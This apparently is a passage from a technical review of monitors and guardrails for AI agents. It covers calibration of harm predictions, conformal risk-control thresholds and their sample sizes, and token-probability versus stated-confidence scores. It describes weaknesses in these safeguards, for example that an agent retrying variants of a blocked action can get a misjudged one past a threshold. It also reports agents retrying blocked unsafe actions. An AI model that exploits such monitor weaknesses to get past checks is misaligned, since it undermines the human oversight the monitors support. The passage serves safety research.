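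The tool-risk probe has the weakest labels. Tatsat and Shater assign tiers by the kind of action, so read-only lookups are mostly low risk and logging in is high risk, regardless of what happened afterwards. Of the 987 test calls, 876 were low risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time, almost as often as the probe. The probe did find 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, so the activations contain some information about the type of action. For the other model, Gemma 3 27B, the probe relied most on features related to passwords and logins. It might well fail to distinguish an agent that logs in as instructed from one that logs in to steal data.

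Good results in use don't prove that the scores are accurate either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that predicts the consequences of each action and blocks those it considers risky. With an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, the guard raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Reversing the guard's predictions raised the safety score further, to 90.1, because the agent got little done. Its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Replacing the guard's explanations with irrelevant text also raised the safety score, by 3.5 points.

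Zhao and colleagues also checked predictions from seven models against recorded trajectories. Because most steps were safe, a model could miss many of the risky ones and still have high overall accuracy. Several models detected a much smaller share of risks beyond the current action. These models were prompted and had not been trained on outcomes, so a fitted predictor might do better, but it would need the same checks.

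### Actions that never ran

A predictor that controls an agent also changes the data it will later learn from. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guard returns a blocked action to the agent with a short explanation, and the agent proposes another from the same state. The log then records the outcome of the replacement, but not whether the blocked action would have done harm. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) notes a similar gap for legitimate actions. A block can change what the agent does next, so we can't tell from the block alone whether the user loses the result they authorised.

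Leaving blocked actions out of the training data is better than recording them as harmless, but the data then lacks outcomes for the actions rated riskiest. In the 1,000-call example, the operator blocks the 100 calls rated at 18% and sees outcomes only for the other 900. If a new version of the agent made calls like those 100 almost perfectly safe, the log would contain no evidence of the change, and the monitor would keep blocking them.

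Human review introduces another bias when reviewers have information the predictor lacks. Suppose a reviewer stops 50 of those 100 calls, including 15 of the 18 harmful ones. The 50 that run cause three harms, a rate of 6%. A predictor trained on them learns 6%, which is correct for calls that a reviewer has approved. If the operator then stopped using the reviewer, the actual rate would be 18%, three times the predicted one.

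Retries bias the estimates further in the same direction. If each harmful variant of a command has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, an agent that tries five independent variants has a 41% chance of getting at least one through. Retrying therefore partly selects for calls that the predictor misjudges. *OSGuard* limits the number of retries, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

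A harm predictor retrained with its own outputs as the missing labels would only confirm its existing estimates. Precog-RM, the predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026), does substitute its own predictions for missing outcomes, but it predicts task success, and the substitution saves computing time in training an agent. It stops some attempts early and uses the predicted reward in place of the one that the attempt would have earned.

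The operator can learn how often risky calls cause harm by letting a random share of them run. If it lets five of the 100 calls through and gives each a weight of 20 in training, the data again represent the whole group on average. In the example, this adds $900 in expected damage and saves $250 in the cost of stopping calls. A company might accept that expense to keep its monitor accurate when the possible harms are small, but nobody should take this risk with the only copy of a database.

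Running actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, avoids the damage. Zhao and colleagues tested each proposed action this way and gave the agent the result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the trajectories. Their sandbox checked one action at a time, so it couldn't reveal harms that took several more steps to occur. Letting the agent continue in the sandbox would catch some of those, but it wouldn't show that somebody would have asked for a deleted file five days later. A person has to judge how to label harms of that kind.

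## The case for limiting harm at a threshold instead of trusting the number

DreamGuard and similar guards compare a score with a threshold, and nobody has shown that their scores match observed frequencies of harm. People who favour limiting harm at a threshold find this acceptable if an operator can bound the rate of harm among the actions that pass. The score then has to rank harmful actions above harmless ones well enough that the guard doesn't block everything, but it doesn't have to be a probability.

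In the 1,000-call example, a threshold of 0.30 on the raw scores lets 900 calls run, and two of them cause harm. The harm rate among those calls is 0.22% whether the monitor rates them at 0.10 or at 0.0022, so a threshold can limit harm even when the scores are inaccurate. *CORA*, the safeguard for phone agents, uses a threshold this way. Its training gives harmful actions extra weight so that the scorer misses fewer of them, which tends to push scores above the true probabilities. A threshold fitted on separate data then compensates for the inflated scores.

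### Choosing a threshold from past trajectories

*CORA* and *ToolChain-CRC* both use conformal risk control, a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that uses labelled cases to choose a threshold at which the expected loss stays below a limit α. *ToolChain-CRC* applies it to whole trajectories:

1. While the agent runs, each step *j* gets a risk score *Sⱼ* between 0 and 1. A later audit labels each step as failed or not.
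2. The trajectory's score is *S* = 1 − ∏(1 − *Sⱼ*), and its label *Y* is 1 if any step failed.
3. The system accepts the trajectory if *S* ≤ λ. The loss *R*(λ) is *Y* for an accepted trajectory and 0 for a rejected one.
4. From *n* past trajectories, the operator picks the largest λ for which (1 + Σ*Rᵢ*(λ)) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next trajectory is then at most α.

Suppose an operator has 999 past trajectories, 50 of them harmful, and wants a limit of 2%. If the threshold would have accepted *k* of the harmful ones, the rule requires (1 + *k*)/1,000 ≤ 0.02, so *k* can be at most 19. The operator raises the threshold as far as possible without accepting a 20th harmful trajectory.

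The extra 1 in the formula is for the next trajectory, whose outcome is unknown. The formula assumes the worst case, that this trajectory is harmful and accepted. If the real outcome were known, the highest threshold that keeps the average loss over all 1,000 trajectories at or below 2% would be the same or higher. The next trajectory is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that threshold is also at most 2%. Lowering a threshold can't add accepted harms, so the 2% limit also holds at the threshold actually chosen.

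"Equally likely to be any of the 1,000" is the assumption of exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past and future trajectories is equally probable. The assumption applies to whole trajectories, so steps within one can depend on each other in any way. For example, a bad retrieval may cause the next three mistakes without affecting the guarantee.

In *ToolChain-CRC*, the scale of the step scores affects how trajectories rank. One step at 0.40 gives a trajectory score of 0.40, and ten steps at 0.06 give 0.46. If another scorer gave the squares of these step scores, the trajectory scores would be 0.16 and 0.035, and the order would reverse. The guarantee doesn't depend on the scale, so it holds with either scorer, but the one that ranks trajectories worse forces the operator to reject more harmless ones.

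### What the limit covers

*ToolChain-CRC* limits the share of all trajectories that are both harmful and accepted. Most operators probably care more about the share of accepted trajectories that are harmful, which can be much larger. *CORA* describes a 1% setting as keeping harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but its formula divides by all proposed actions. If the agent executes half of its proposals, up to 2% of the executed actions can be harmful.

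The choice of denominator matters because the theorem, as stated in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Accepting one more trajectory can never reduce the number of accepted harms, but it can reduce the harm rate among accepted trajectories. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses without this property. The guarantee then depends on how much the risk at the chosen setting changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data. This extension might also help with interventions that do damage themselves, such as stopping an agent halfway through moving a set of files.

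The difference between the two rates is large in *ToolChain-CRC*'s most realistic test. A program without a language model answered questions by retrieving passages and sometimes using a counting tool. Failures were errors in retrieval, tool use or answers, not harm. In the second half of the test, retrieval became harder, and 91% of tasks had a retrieval failure. The method kept its measured risk at 5.5%, below the 8% target, but it intervened in 86.4% of tasks and accepted only the other 13.6%. The paper defines the loss so that the 5.5% is a share of all tasks, which means about 40% of the accepted tasks had failed.

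The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In the example with 999 trajectories, the true rate at the chosen threshold would exceed 2% for about 47% of calibration sets and would exceed 2.6% for about 10% of them. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) objects that an operator needs a guarantee that applies to its own deployment and holds whenever someone checks.

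An average can also hide the most dangerous part of a tool call. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on violations for different kinds of field, such as the recipient of a payment and the body of an email. A field counts as violated if untrusted text has changed it against the user's intent. Recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so a 1% limit over all fields allows violations in up to 8% of targets. With GPT-4o, an overall limit of 10% let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, while separate limits let through none.

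*ToolChain-CRC*'s threshold applies to a complete trajectory, which is too late to prevent harm from actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a file. The method includes an alarm that can stop a run early, but its theorem limits false alarms, not missed harms.

A possible fix is to end the run as soon as the running score, including the proposed action, passes the threshold, and to count only the harm done before that point. The running score never falls, and a higher threshold can't end a run sooner, so the loss still never decreases as the threshold rises and the same rule applies. Logs of unguarded runs are enough to compute this loss. They are no longer enough if the agent may try another action after a block, because they don't show what would have followed.

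### When the agent or its tools change

A new version of the agent or a redesigned payment service breaks exchangeability. *ToolChain-CRC* responds by giving more weight to past trajectories that resemble current ones. With weights *wᵢ* that sum to 1, the effective sample size is 1/Σ*wᵢ*², which is small if only a few past trajectories are similar. The operator then has to lower the limit by

√(ln(*m*/δ) / (2 × effective sample size)),

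where *m* is the number of candidate thresholds and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Under drift, the guaranteed risk is α + *LW*. Here *W* is the distance between the current trajectories and the weighted past ones, and *L* is the most that risk can change per unit of distance. Nobody knows *L* or *W* exactly, so the paper estimates both and treats the result as a warning, not a certificate.

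After retrieval became harder in the question-answering test, the risk was 35.5% with a threshold on the final answer's score alone, 22.9% with a trajectory threshold that lacked the drift correction, and 5.5% with the full method. In the paper's simulated tests, the trajectory threshold kept the risk below 8% even without the drift correction, so most of the gain there came from scoring the whole trajectory.

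The theory gives much weaker assurance than these results might suggest. The effective sample size in the question-answering test averaged 321, so with 20 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.1, the operator would have to lower the limit by 9.1 percentage points, more than the 8% target itself. In a separate audit, the median margin for drift and sample size was 67.5 points. The measured risk in that audit was 0.3%, but only because the system intervened in 97.7% of tasks. When the margin is this large, the paper recommends intervening more often, collecting new trajectories or sending cases to people.

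Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds from one dataset to another without such corrections, and the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 transfers. The errors were in extracted text and answers, in cases where the error rate was already above the limit before filtering. Agents add a difficulty because their actions change the situations they face. Lin and colleagues list conformal guarantees under this kind of shift as an open problem.

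### How many records a low limit needs

In *CASEL*, Zhang and colleagues use a stronger kind of guarantee. It limits the average loss among the actions that run directly, and it holds with a stated confidence for the particular calibration set. The loss of an action is its consequence, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the action is faulty, and 0 otherwise. A threshold qualifies if

(observed average loss) + √(ln(*K*/δ) / (2*n*)) ≤ ε,

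where *n* is the number of accepted calibration records, *K* the number of thresholds under consideration and ε the limit. The square root is the margin of error, and it comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality needs independent records, so the calibration set contains only one action from each trajectory.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in their simulation with *K* = 20 and δ = 0.1. The relevant thresholds accepted between 62% and 69% of the 40,000 calibration records, which gives a margin of about 0.010. The lowest limit the rule could certify was 1.4%, although the true average loss at that threshold was 0.35%. With 160,000 records, the rule could certify a limit of 0.9%, and in 8 of 20 runs it could certify 0.8%. The true loss never exceeded a certified limit.

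Halving the margin takes four times as many records. A margin of 0.001 needs about 2.6 million accepted records (ln(200)/(2 × 0.001²)), each from a separate trajectory, and few operators could collect that many.

But that number is large mostly because the inequality allows for losses as variable as coin flips. When the outcome is either harm or no harm, an exact binomial bound needs far less data. If the true harm rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 independent records would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 harm-free records show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Checking 20 thresholds with 90% confidence overall, as in *CASEL*, would take about 5,300 harm-free records.

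Rahman and colleagues use the exact bound. A 1% limit requires about 300 harm-free records, but they had only 91 fields containing credentials, such as passwords, across all their models. A sample of that size supports a limit of about 3%.

For a 0.1% limit, 3,000 records are enough only if all of them are free of harm. A single harm raises the number needed to about 4,700, and five harms raise it to about 10,500. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 harm-free records.

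For losses between 0 and 1, Kotte tests a bound that uses the observed variance. With *CASEL*'s figures, it would give a margin of roughly 0.002 instead of 0.010, because rare losses vary little. In Kotte's tests at limits below 20%, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of 716 configurations, and the variance-based bound certified 72.

A third method, which works like a series of bets, certified 80. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each record, multiplies that wealth by 1 + κ(ε − *r*), where ε is the limit, *r* is the record's loss and κ is the size of the bet. Harm-free records increase the wealth slightly, and a harm reduces it sharply. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With κ at Kotte's maximum of one half, certifying a 0.1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 harm-free records.

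This kind of test suits a deployment that someone checks repeatedly, because the bound holds at every moment. *Conformal Selective Acting* runs such a test for each candidate threshold and uses the loosest one that has passed.

A strict limit requires blocking some actions, however good the bound is. Kotte notes that if the base rate μ exceeds the limit ε, any method has to reject at least (μ − ε)/(1 − ε) of cases. The minimum is 1.5% in the 1,000-call example, where the base rate is 2% and the limit is 0.5%. The monitor in that example has to stop 10% of calls, because its high-scoring group includes 82 harmless ones. At a limit of 0.1% it has to stop every call, since even those in its low-scoring group cause harm 0.22% of the time. Recalibration would not change either result.

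Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in recorded runs of six models. At a 2% limit, violations in target fields stayed at or below 0.3% whether the detector's AUROC was 0.93 or 0.71. But with the weaker detector, the only one usable in practice, rejecting flagged calls lowered estimated task success from 35.1% to 9.9%.

A limit also does not reduce harm if the agent already meets it. On 150 deliberately harmful phone tasks, *CORA* had a harm rate of 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for the AutoGLM agent without a guard. The share of tasks handled correctly did improve, from 44% to 80%.

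### How much calibration changed decisions in CASEL

*CASEL*'s simulation is the most direct evidence on whether calibrated probabilities lead to better decisions, though it assumes both the faults and the effects of the safeguards. Cutting ECE by 94.5% lowered the share of trajectories with harmful side effects by only 1.20 percentage points, to 7.02%. Taking consequences into account lowered it far more.

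Choosing the safeguard based on whether an action can be undone also mattered far more than calibration. The rate was 15.53% when verification was the only safeguard.

Calibration has a small effect only when the budget for checks is fixed. When Zhang and colleagues halved every estimated probability and left the cost weights alone, the harm rate rose from 7.02% to 16.6%. Halving doesn't change how actions rank by probability, yet the rate for the rule that uses only that ranking also rose, from 14.75% to 23.4% at the same cost. The extra harm must therefore come largely from doing fewer checks. An operator who has already decided how many actions to review can manage with a good ranking. But if the estimates determine how many actions to review, an error of a factor of two can more than double the harm.

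Zhang and colleagues also tried a budget for each trajectory. The system added up the expected harm of the actions it ran directly and required a safeguard when an action would push the total past a limit. With the same amount of computing, this raised the rate of harmful trajectories to 11.82%, because the system sent low-risk late actions to review once the budget was full. The budget's guarantee holds only if every estimate is at least as large as the true expected harm. The estimates were too low for 54% of the actions run directly, which is unsurprising because even a well-calibrated estimate is often too low for an individual action.

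Setting separate limits for different stakes also takes more records, because each limit needs its own. An operator who wants a 0.1% limit for payments and another for file deletions needs about 3,000 harm-free records of each. One calibrated score can cover both, but the operator still has to use payment records to check its accuracy for payments.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

The November 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues raises a different doubt, about whether predictions of harm improve decisions at all. It compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acts without predictions. In the second, it can consult a prediction model about a planned action but is free to ignore the answer. In the third, the prediction model checks every eligible action, and a gate returns risky ones to the agent for revision. The table shows safety scores followed by task-completion scores,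 both out of 100, on simulated office workflows.

| Agent model | No predictions | Optional predictions | Enforced predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional predictions lowered the safety score for two of the four models. Enforced predictions raised it for all four, but used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions. In a second environment, with household tasks, enforced predictions raised the share of tasks Gemini completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered it for the other three models.

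Agents often responded to optional predictions without becoming safer. In the office workflows, they changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. In one case, an agent prepared a compliance filing, received a predicted risk of zero and submitted the filing. The evaluator then recorded a violation of an access rule.

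The predictions were also weaker for later actions than for the current one. In all four set-ups, Qwen3.5-27B detected a smaller share of the risky actions in recorded workflows at each of the five later steps than at the first. A harm probability that covers the next week depends on later steps like these.

Safety gains could also persist when the predictions were damaged. The irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by 3.5 points but lowered its task completion from 82.4 to 71.9, and it lowered both scores for Gemini. If irrelevant text can make an agent as safe as a real forecast does, calibrating the forecast seems like wasted effort.

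### A gate that doesn't depend on the agent's reading

One argument for a fixed gate is that it works whether or not the agent understands the warning. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions in five ways. Four of them removed or garbled the explanation but kept the judgment of whether the action was risky. The gate acts on that judgment, so it could still block risky actions, and one would expect the gain in safety to last. These four tests show that the explanation matters less than the block, but they don't test whether the risk estimate matters.

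Only the fifth corruption reversed the judgment, moving every score to the other side of the threshold. In this test, Qwen's safety score rose because the agent got little done. Gemini's safety score reached 100 while its task-completion score fell to 4.7, so these figures are better evidence about the safety score than about the value of accurate predictions.

There is good evidence for taking the decision away from the agent. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models difficult exam questions that they could answer or skip. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and skipping earned zero, so answering beats skipping on average only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The models almost never skipped, even when λ was 100. The researchers then used this threshold and the models' stated confidence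 to decide which questions to skip. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's average score, by 0.31 to 0.69 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

All ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by skipping every question. The stated confidences had ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, so the formula let through many answers it should have stopped. An outside rule that compares a number with a threshold computed from the loss assigned to each outcome needs that number to be calibrated. A threshold fitted to past outcomes does not need calibrated numbers, but it still needs a score that ranks cases well.

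*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence about events nobody could predict moved agents' stated probabilities by 3 points and their decisions by 48. A gate based on those probabilities would hardly have reacted to the fabrication. But the probabilities also ranked outcomes worse than chance, so they would have given the gate little useful information.

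One of Zhao and colleagues' household runs shows how a fixed gate fails when the risk estimate is too low. An agent planned to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, which the simulator didn't allow. The agent then proposed pouring again with the strip still live. This time the prediction model put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. A threshold fitted to outcomes could have been low enough to stop the second attempt if the calibration data had included retries like this one.

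## Whether to start from token probabilities or stated percentages

Recalibration and fitted thresholds both depend on a score that ranks actions well. A prompted model can supply two such scores without further training: the token probability of an answer word such as "yes", and a percentage that the model writes out. Researchers disagree about which is the better starting point, partly because some compare raw calibration, some compare calibration after rescaling, and others compare discrimination. A score can be better on one of these measures and worse on another. Raw calibration matters little to an operator who will recalibrate anyway.

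### Fine gradations and round numbers

A token probability can take almost any value. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01% for one command and 1% for another, the log-odds are −9.2 and −4.6, far enough apart for a fitted slope and intercept to turn them into clearly different risks. The same model might well write "0%" for both commands if asked for percentages.

To measure how strongly stated values cluster, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini gave "100" for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. Even with so few values in common use, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88.

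Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model they tested. The 0 to 20 scale is too coarse for harm probabilities, because its first step above zero is already 5%. A narrower range, such as 0 to 10%, might not help. When the researchers raised the scale's minimum from 0 to 60, the models still clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

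Deployed systems often hide token probabilities, so *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) relies on stated probabilities. People also favour stated percentages because a model can reason in writing before giving one, but a program can read the token probability of "yes" after such reasoning too.

### Tian and colleagues' result and what came after it

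Much of the case for stated percentages comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on three sets of factual questions. All of these models were trained on human feedback, which the researchers argue encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer occurs. If an action has a 2% risk of harm, "No" is the better answer to "Will this cause harm?", and a model trained this way may give that answer with near-certainty. A request for a percentage at least asks the model for the risk itself.

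Many of the models' interfaces did not provide token probabilities, so they instead drew ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. In the table, "sampled" is this share, and "stated" is the probability that the model wrote beside a single guess. Selective accuracy is the model's accuracy on the questions it is most confident about, averaged over different numbers of those questions, so higher is better.

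| Sampled / stated | ECE, raw | ECE after temperature scaling | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.067 / 0.038 | 0.950 / 0.937 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.165 / 0.084 | 0.820 / 0.843 |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.124 / 0.067 | 0.865 / 0.793 |
| Llama-2, SciQ | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.189 / 0.053 | 0.707 / 0.648 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling in every row, before and after scaling. For Llama-2, however, its selective accuracy was clearly worse on these two datasets, and its Brier score on TriviaQA after scaling was 0.186, against 0.156 for sampling. Part of that gap may come from a difference in accuracy, because the most common of ten answers can be right more often than a single guess.

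The prompt had a large effect on calibration. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each lowered its ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not improve the stated probabilities. For harm, the equivalent prompt would ask for several possible outcomes of a command, each with its own probability.

Later work showed that whether token probability or stated confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones can depend on the text placed before the answer when the token probability is computed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changed only that text and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed. Across five open models and four sets of questions, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities averaged 0.568 when computed after a bare question and 0.757 when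 computed after the prompt that had produced the answer. Using the original prompt also raised the average token probability from 0.149 to 0.732.

A correction fitted with one of these prompts failed with the other. When Kim and Kang fitted and tested isotonic regression on the bare question, the average Brier score was 0.196. When they used the correction fitted with the other prompt instead, the score rose to 0.320, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. An operator should therefore refit the correction whenever the monitor's prompt changes.

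A yes-or-no question about harm is probably less sensitive to the prompt than these free-text answers. In a multiple-choice version, changing the prompt never reversed which score ranked better. The gap in ECE between the two scores changed by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions and found that the only well-calibrated measure was agreement among ten sampled answers. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer label. For many models, P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, was close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. Stated confidence also clustered at high values.

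Reasoning models differed by developer. The gpt-oss and Magistral models settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their token probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and kept more moderate probabilities.

Müller and colleagues warn that rescaling can't restore a ranking that the scores have lost. Extreme scores may still preserve the ranking, though. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% look the same on a calibration chart, but rescaling with a temperature of 6 turns them into 68% and 82%.

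Stated percentages often leave less for recalibration to recover than token probabilities do. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for one model's stated confidence on medical exam questions was about 47.9. The model had stated values from 50% to 100%, and scaling compressed them to between 50% and 62%. A stated 95% becomes 51.5%, so nearly all the remaining spread is between answers stated at 100% and the rest. The 62% figure also depends on which number just below 100% is substituted for a stated 100% before scaling.

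### Evidence from safety tasks

Huang and colleagues included a stated estimate and a token probability, P(True), among the baselines for ProbGuard, their monitor for unsafe text. The stated estimate had a lower Brier score than P(True) in all nine combinations of model and prompt set, and a lower ECE in seven. The table shows two clear wins for the stated estimate and one near-tie.

| Stated / P(True) | Brier score | ECE |
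|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, PKU prompts | 0.038 / 0.263 | 0.054 / 0.310 |
| Qwen3-8B, PKU prompts | 0.152 / 0.256 | 0.169 / 0.260 |
| Llama3-8B, SEval prompts | 0.373 / 0.375 | 0.375 / 0.360 |

The stated estimate beat P(True) in all nine comparisons, but this settles only how the raw scores compare. Huang and colleagues describe no rescaling of either score and report no AUROC. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of at most 0.25, yet P(True) exceeded that in seven settings and the stated estimate in two. Scores that do worse than a constant must have large errors of scale, which a slope and an intercept might remove. The result is a good reason to prefer stated estimates if nobody is going to recalibrate the scores.

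*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports more of what an operator needs. Six general-purpose models judged about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Each model answered (A) to flag the text or (B) to leave it, and stated its confidence from 1 to 10. The token score is the probability of the chosen letter. The token score and the stated confidence therefore both measure confidence in the verdict, not the probability that the text is harmful.

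Hu measures ranking with AURC, the error rate among the model's most confident verdicts, averaged over different cutoffs for how many to keep. A lower AURC is better.

| Model | Token ECE, raw | Token ECE, rescaled | Stated ECE, raw | Token AURC | Stated AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
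| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

Before rescaling, stated confidence is better calibrated than token confidence for all six models, as it was in ProbGuard's table. Token confidence ranks errors better for all six, although the margin is small for Qwen2.5-7B. After temperature scaling, token confidence has a lower ECE than raw stated confidence for five of the six, but this comparison is unfair because Hu did not rescale the stated scores. The ranking comparison is still fair because temperature scaling would not change its result.

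Agreement among five sampled verdicts ranked errors worse than token confidence did for every model, which seems to contradict Müller and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Long chains of reasoning can end in different answers, so disagreement among them is informative. A model that gives one letter a probability of 99% will usually choose it five times out of five, so the token probability contains detail that the samples don't show.

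Token scores also have a weakness in this benchmark, because some models are biased toward a particular letter. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo-2-7B's false alarm rate on a set of moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds of "flag" would cancel a constant bias toward one letter, but it would require a second query.

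### An accuracy signal inside the model

A model's activations can contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such information in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times, then fitted a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations just before the model starts to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

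Each probe defines a direction in activation space, and the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Because a single pair of directions could miss a wider overlap, Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets of the same size. So the stated confidence seems to depend very little on the signal that tracks success.

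Miao and Ungar also report that asking for a solution and a confidence together makes the problem worse. In a related measurement, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to give a solution. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, so the result is weak evidence about percentages that a model states after reasoning.

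Their method makes the stated confidence follow the internal signal:

1. The first probe reads the activations for a question, and isotonic regression converts its output into a target confidence.
2. The researchers take the average activations behind high stated confidence and subtract the average behind low stated confidence. The difference is a steering vector.
3. On separate questions, they add this vector to the activations at strengths from −2 to 2 and record the average confidence that the model states at each strength.
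4. For a new question, they pick the strength that should produce the target. The model then states its confidence 50 times, and the average is the final estimate.

On mathematics problems, steering cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The raw token probability of the answer had errors of 68 to 75 points.

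All the new information in the final number comes from the probe. Steering only makes the model's text agree with the probe, which helps a person who reads that text. A program that decides whether to run a command could use the probe's calibrated output directly and skip 50 generations. The program would need access to the model's activations, and a probe for harm would need labelled examples of harm.

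### Choosing or combining scores for risky actions

None of these comparisons uses harm from an agent's action as the outcome, so an operator would have to run one that does. For a fair comparison, the operator would get a token probability and a stated percentage from the same model for each labelled action, fit Platt scaling to each type of score, and compare their Brier scores on tasks not used for the fitting. Platt scaling removes most of the miscalibration, so the remaining difference shows which type of score better separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

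Given Hu's ranking results, token probabilities are probably the better starting point where they are available. They should help most with low-risk actions, because the model may state "0%" for all of them but give them different token probabilities. This matters for the $100,000 payment discussed earlier, because its threshold is only 0.05%.

Stated percentages are the natural choice when the interface doesn't provide token probabilities, as OpenAI's didn't for GPT-5.4-mini in Hu's tests. They may also suit some reasoning models better. In Müller and colleagues' benchmark, the gpt-oss models, whose token probabilities went to the extremes, showed the most notable improvement in stated confidence. Training can also change which is the better starting point, since token entropy stopped being useful when Hathidara trained agents to state their confidence.

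When a model monitors another agent, a correction fitted on the model's judgments of its own actions may be wrong. Kim and Kang gave models answers that they had not written and asked for a probability. The models rated a correct answer only 5.6 percentage points higher than another model's plausible wrong one. Token probabilities were also lower for answers from another prompt than for answers generated in the same one.

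Combining the scores makes sense when they make different mistakes. The simplest way is a logistic regression on both log-odds,

*q* = σ(*a z*₁ + *b z*₂ + *c*),

where *z*₁ comes from the token probability and *z*₂ from the stated percentage. The stated value can then set the rough level of risk while the token probability orders the many actions that share the same round number. This takes one more fitted parameter than Platt scaling. If the two scores nearly duplicate each other, 20 labelled harms won't determine *a* and *b* separately, and the operator should keep the single score that did better in the test.

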